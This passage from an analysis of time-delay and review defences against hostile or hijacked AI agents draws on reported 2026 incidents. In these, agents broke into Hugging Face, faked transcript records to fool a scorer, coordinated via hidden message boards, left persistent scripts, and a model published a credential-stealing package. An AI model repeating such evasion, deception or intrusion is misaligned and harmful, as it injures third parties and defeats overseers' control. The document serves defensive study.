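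A median of 3.1 hours corresponds to a removal rate of about 20 percent an hour. If that rate had stayed constant, only about one release in 200 would have lasted a full day, but 5 of the 41 did, counting one whose removal time is unknown. The obvious attacks disappear quickly and the better-hidden ones last much longer, so a delay based on the median would be too short for the attacks that are hardest to find.

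Cooldowns have not stopped people from attacking. The programmer Willison (2026) described a successful attack on a Rust package in August 2026. He guessed that cooldowns were the best available defence, in the hope that "someone else" would spot the attack during the wait. That someone is often a security company that scans new releases. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that waiting cannot show that a release is safe. The security company Datadog adds that ordinary programming mistakes can outlast any cooldown, because scanners for malicious code do not check for them.

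The wait also has to start at the right moment. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack on add-ons for AI agents that researchers at the company SafeDep demonstrated in January 2026. The attacker publishes a harmless add-on that fetches the latest version of another package each time it runs. Long after people have reviewed the add-on, the attacker makes that package malicious. A seven-day wait for every new version of the package would give scanners a chance to detect the malicious code, while a seven-day wait before installing the add-on would not help.

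An AI agent has carried out a real attack like this. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI during a hacking exercise that it had concluded was a simulation. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. A one-day cooldown would have protected ordinary users. However, one of the 15 systems was a security company's scanner, which has to open new packages early to be useful. The package stole credentials from the scanner, which the agent used to get further into the company's systems.

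### Attackers who run their own agents

Abdullahi (2026) reported in October 2026, in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, that AI agents had entered those systems through third-party software. The agents belonged to Cathedral, a security start-up working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), they reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chat messages. Anthropic said that Cathedral had earlier spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the reported 12 hours may cover only the route that worked.

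Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. If the agents had been making payments, a 24-hour hold might well have lasted long enough for access to be cut off before the money moved. But Cathedral's agents were reading files, and data is stolen as soon as it is read. To protect it with a delay, a company would have to make its own staff wait before reading it too.

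Here the hazard rate is the chance that the target notices an intruding agent and locks it out. If the agent is caught, the attacker might lose a stolen password, a rented computer or a method that stops working once the target fixes the weakness. Cathedral risked even less, because it meant to report what it found. An attacker who knows about a delay can tell his agents, and agents that run into one can report back.

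The main advantage of using agents is that an attacker can make many attempts and lose little when most of them fail. At the 3 percent success rate of the public hijacking contest, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Attempts that wait in the same queue are riskier for the attacker. Suppose a hundred agents each have one withdrawal pending, and each withdrawal has a 1 percent chance an hour of attracting attention. There is a 63 percent chance that someone notices at least one of them in the first hour. If the defender cancels only that withdrawal, the attacker still has 99, but the attacker may lose them all if the defender freezes every withdrawal that resembles it. A delay is therefore a much greater threat to a large group of agents when one discovery leads to a search for the rest.

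### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of agents pursuing an aim that their operator would reject took place in July 2026. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

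OpenAI let three outside researchers examine about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what amounts to an accidental experiment on how agents behave when they expect to be detected. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate any flag directly. OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted these flags, but the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw.

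The agents believed in a check that did not exist, and this changed what they did. Instead of handing in the calculated flags, many looked for ways to fool the scorer. They broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. At least 20 percent of the agents in the sample showed clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7 percent faked the record of a command, though only in small tests. The threat of detection discouraged a minor form of cheating but led the agents to do something much worse.

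The agents often wrote about evading automatic security checks, usually one that was blocking their next step, but very rarely about evading people. The three researchers caution that they relied on AI models to search the transcripts and may have missed examples. A model can also take something into account without writing it down. Still, if the agents thought so little about human reviewers, merely having a person check a queue would probably not have deterred them.

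### What capture costs an agent

The Hugging Face agents did respond to one kind of loss, failing their task. One had set up a script to collect information about the scorer, and considered adding a way to tamper with the scoring. In its written reasoning, it estimated the chance that tampering would help at under 5 percent, and the risk that it would spoil the task at perhaps over 20 percent. Much like a bank robber who leaves early, the agent weighed the likely gain against the risk and dropped the idea. It deleted the script minutes before it submitted its answer.

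The same concern had the opposite effect on agents that thought they had already failed. Many had seen a calculated flag and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. Other agents recruited them for experiments that might crash the recruits' runs. One recruit hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but decided that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that the sacrifice was rational. An agent like this loses nothing if it is caught, so by the break-even formula no delay is long enough to deter it.

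Losing one agent also did not discourage the others. When one tried to force its computer to reset and went silent, the rest concluded within about ten minutes that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. The loss helped them avoid a mistake rather than frightening them, as an arrest may frighten other robbers.

Discovery eventually had serious consequences for the main model. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down the work it knew of that involved that family of models and locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it, including copies that had taken no part in the break-in. An agent that cared about its model's future should have counted this as an enormous loss, but there is little sign that these agents did.

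An agent's beliefs about its situation also matter. In the exercise that led to the malicious package, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The model considered whether the internet was real, decided it was not, and took the scanners that installed its package for scripted parts of the exercise. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. But a hostile agent could make the same mistake, and if it believed it was in a simulation, it might treat the delay as part of the test and assume that being caught would be harmless.

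### How long agents went undetected

The hazard rate for a hostile agent is the chance in each hour that someone notices it and acts. The 2026 incidents suggest that this can be very low. On June 27, before the break-in, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which on-call staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym test. The staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, OpenAI took the shared software store offline after the agents had crashed it, but resumed the hacking tests two days later.

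OpenAI's agents reached the internet on July 8 and were running commands on Hugging Face's computers by July 11. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13, about two days after the first malicious upload. OpenAI did not connect the agents to the break-in until July 20, twelve days after they got online.

Anthropic took longer to detect its cases. After OpenAI's announcement, it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest break-in was in April, and Anthropic had identified all three by July 24. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

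A seven-day delay on some final step would have outlasted Hugging Face's response, but it would have expired before OpenAI's response and long before Anthropic's review. These cases show that an alarm shortens an agent's exposure only if the person who receives it is ready to stop the work. Nobody was watching a queue of pending actions, so we can't tell from these cases how quickly a reviewer would have responded.

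### Can an AI agent wait for ever?

An AI agent doesn't get bored, hungry or frightened, but a single agent usually can't wait indefinitely, because operators give agents limited budgets and stop them when a job ends. At about half past one on July 12, many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside had shut them down. They included the most important coordinators, and the attack lost much of its force. The next day, other agents found that their stolen credentials no longer worked. One wrote that it would wait until the service recovered, apparently unaware that Hugging Face had locked it out.

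However, one agent can leave its work for another, so replacing a model may not end an attack. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on July 6, but some agents from a model that had used such boards in training rebuilt one within days. On July 19, agents using a different internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in the software store and used them to regain administrator access.

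Some actions also continue without the agent that started them. One agent installed a script on Hugging Face's computers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Others left scripts that could send information to the message board after the agents had shut down. A pending payment will likewise go through on schedule even if the agent that requested it has shut down.

METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that agents working inside AI companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them highly robust. A long delay would have been a serious obstacle to any such operation that had to survive until the delay ended. METR expected robustness to increase as models improved.

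A company can make the agent's limited life count by requiring it to confirm a request after the delay, as some time-delay locks require a second entry of the code. Let *h* be the hazard rate, *s* the rate at which sessions end and *d* the delay. If only the original session can confirm, the chance that a hostile request goes through is:

**e^(−(h + s)d)**

Suppose someone has a 1 percent chance each hour of noticing a hostile request, and sessions last 12 hours on average. With a 24-hour delay, the request has a 79 percent chance of going through if no confirmation is needed and an 11 percent chance if the original session must confirm it. The difference disappears if a later agent can confirm the request instead.

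Honest requests would lapse too, because 86 percent of the sessions in this example would end before they could confirm anything. The company would soon have to let other sessions confirm requests, which would also help a hostile agent that had left a note for its successor. Confirmation therefore works best for rare, large transfers, where a person can confirm the honest requests instead.

### A payment agent with three possible delays

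Suppose a company's AI agent can pay suppliers, and hidden instructions cause it to request a $50,000 transfer to an outsider. The company can delay payments by 5 minutes, 24 hours or 7 days, with or without someone reviewing the pending payments.

Suppose the reviewer checks the queue once a day, with an 80 percent chance of stopping the payment at the first check. Suppose also that the chance falls to 20 percent at each later check, because someone who has already judged a payment genuine will probably do so again. Without a reviewer, suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each hour that somebody happens to notice the payment.

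The last column uses the break-even formula to show how much discovery would have to cost the outsider to deter him.

| Delay | Daily review | Chance of stopping the payment | Outsider's expected take | Loss needed to deter him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | No | 0.01% | $50,000 | $600 million |
| 5 minutes | Yes | 0.3% | $49,900 | $18 million |
| 24 hours | No | 2.4% | $48,800 | $2.1 million |
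| 24 hours | Yes | 80% | $10,000 | $12,500 |
| 7 days | No | 15% | $42,300 | $270,000 |
| 7 days | Yes | 95% | $2,600 | $2,800 |

The five-minute delay is useless in both cases because the payment will almost always leave before the reviewer next checks. A week's delay without a reviewer is much less effective than a day's delay with one. The outsider might well value a reusable trick at more than $12,500, so a reviewed 24-hour delay could deter him if he knew about it. It would not deter someone who could replace the trick for $20, although the company would still stop four such payments in five.

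Once the delay is a day long, adding another reviewer helps more than extending it. Two people who each check the payment once within 24 hours, without knowing the other's decision, would stop it 96 percent of the time. That is slightly better than one person checking for a week, and suppliers get their money six days sooner.

These figures assume that somebody reviews pending payments every day. If the reviewer has weekends off, a payment requested on Friday evening will clear a 24-hour delay before anyone sees it. Robbers have to come when the bank is open, but an attacker can use hidden instructions to tell an agent to wait until Friday. The company should therefore count the delay in working days.

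Suppose the outsider instead has the agent request ten payments of $5,000, each so ordinary that the reviewer has only a 30 percent chance of spotting it. If the reviewer rejects only the payments they spot, seven will get through on average, for a total of $35,000. If the reviewer holds everything from the agent after spotting one bad payment, the chance that all ten get through is under 3 percent, and the expected take falls to about $1,400.

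For a hostile agent acting for itself, the chances of stopping the payment are the same, but the last column may be meaningless. No one knows how to put a dollar value on a model losing its future, or whether a particular model would care about that loss. A company can rely on the table's third column but would be unwise to count on deterrence as well.

### When a deterrent delay suits an agent

A delay can deter an outsider who controls a compromised agent if he has something to lose that he cannot easily replace. He may have spent months getting access, or have a method that works on many companies until one of them discovers it. The company has to announce the delay where he will see it before he attacks. It must also delay every other way of moving the money, and any change to the delay itself, for the same reasons an exchange must.

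To deter a hostile agent, the company can state the delay in the agent's instructions, and should add that people will review pending requests. It is unclear whether this would deter an agent, but instructions can change behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym tasks with the supporting software and instructions from one of its commercial products, including instructions to stay within bounds. In these preliminary tests, the agents' tendency to break into outside systems fell to less than 1 percent of its level under the plainer instructions that OpenAI uses to test research models. The experiment did not separate the effect of forbidding the behaviour from the effect of any threat of discovery.

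The agent should also be able to tell a pending request from a failed one, because if it mistakes a delay for a fault, it may start looking for another way to pay. The Hugging Face agents worked around obstacles when the intended route was closed, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on their message board were among those that no model had solved. The Claude model that published the malicious package also worked around obstacles. It needed an email address, which required a phone number, and it tried several ways of getting money to buy one. When those failed, it found an email provider that didn't require a number.

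None of this is a reason to choose a wait of a few minutes. The Italian robbers stayed about four minutes on average because they were in a public place and could lose years of freedom. An agent is not in a public place. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or nearly five a minute. At that rate, the agents could take about 24 more actions during a five-minute wait, and a person would hardly have time to read the first one.

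The agents sometimes gave one another too little time to respond. One announced a risky step on the message board, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

If the reviewers are people, the length of the delay should depend on when they will look and how long they need to understand what they see. Understanding can take a lot of work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of AI computing credit over six days to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts and messages. An automated reviewer can be much faster. When OpenAI tried one on records of the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. With a reviewer like that, a five-minute hold might be ample, and the company could set the length by timing the reviewer.
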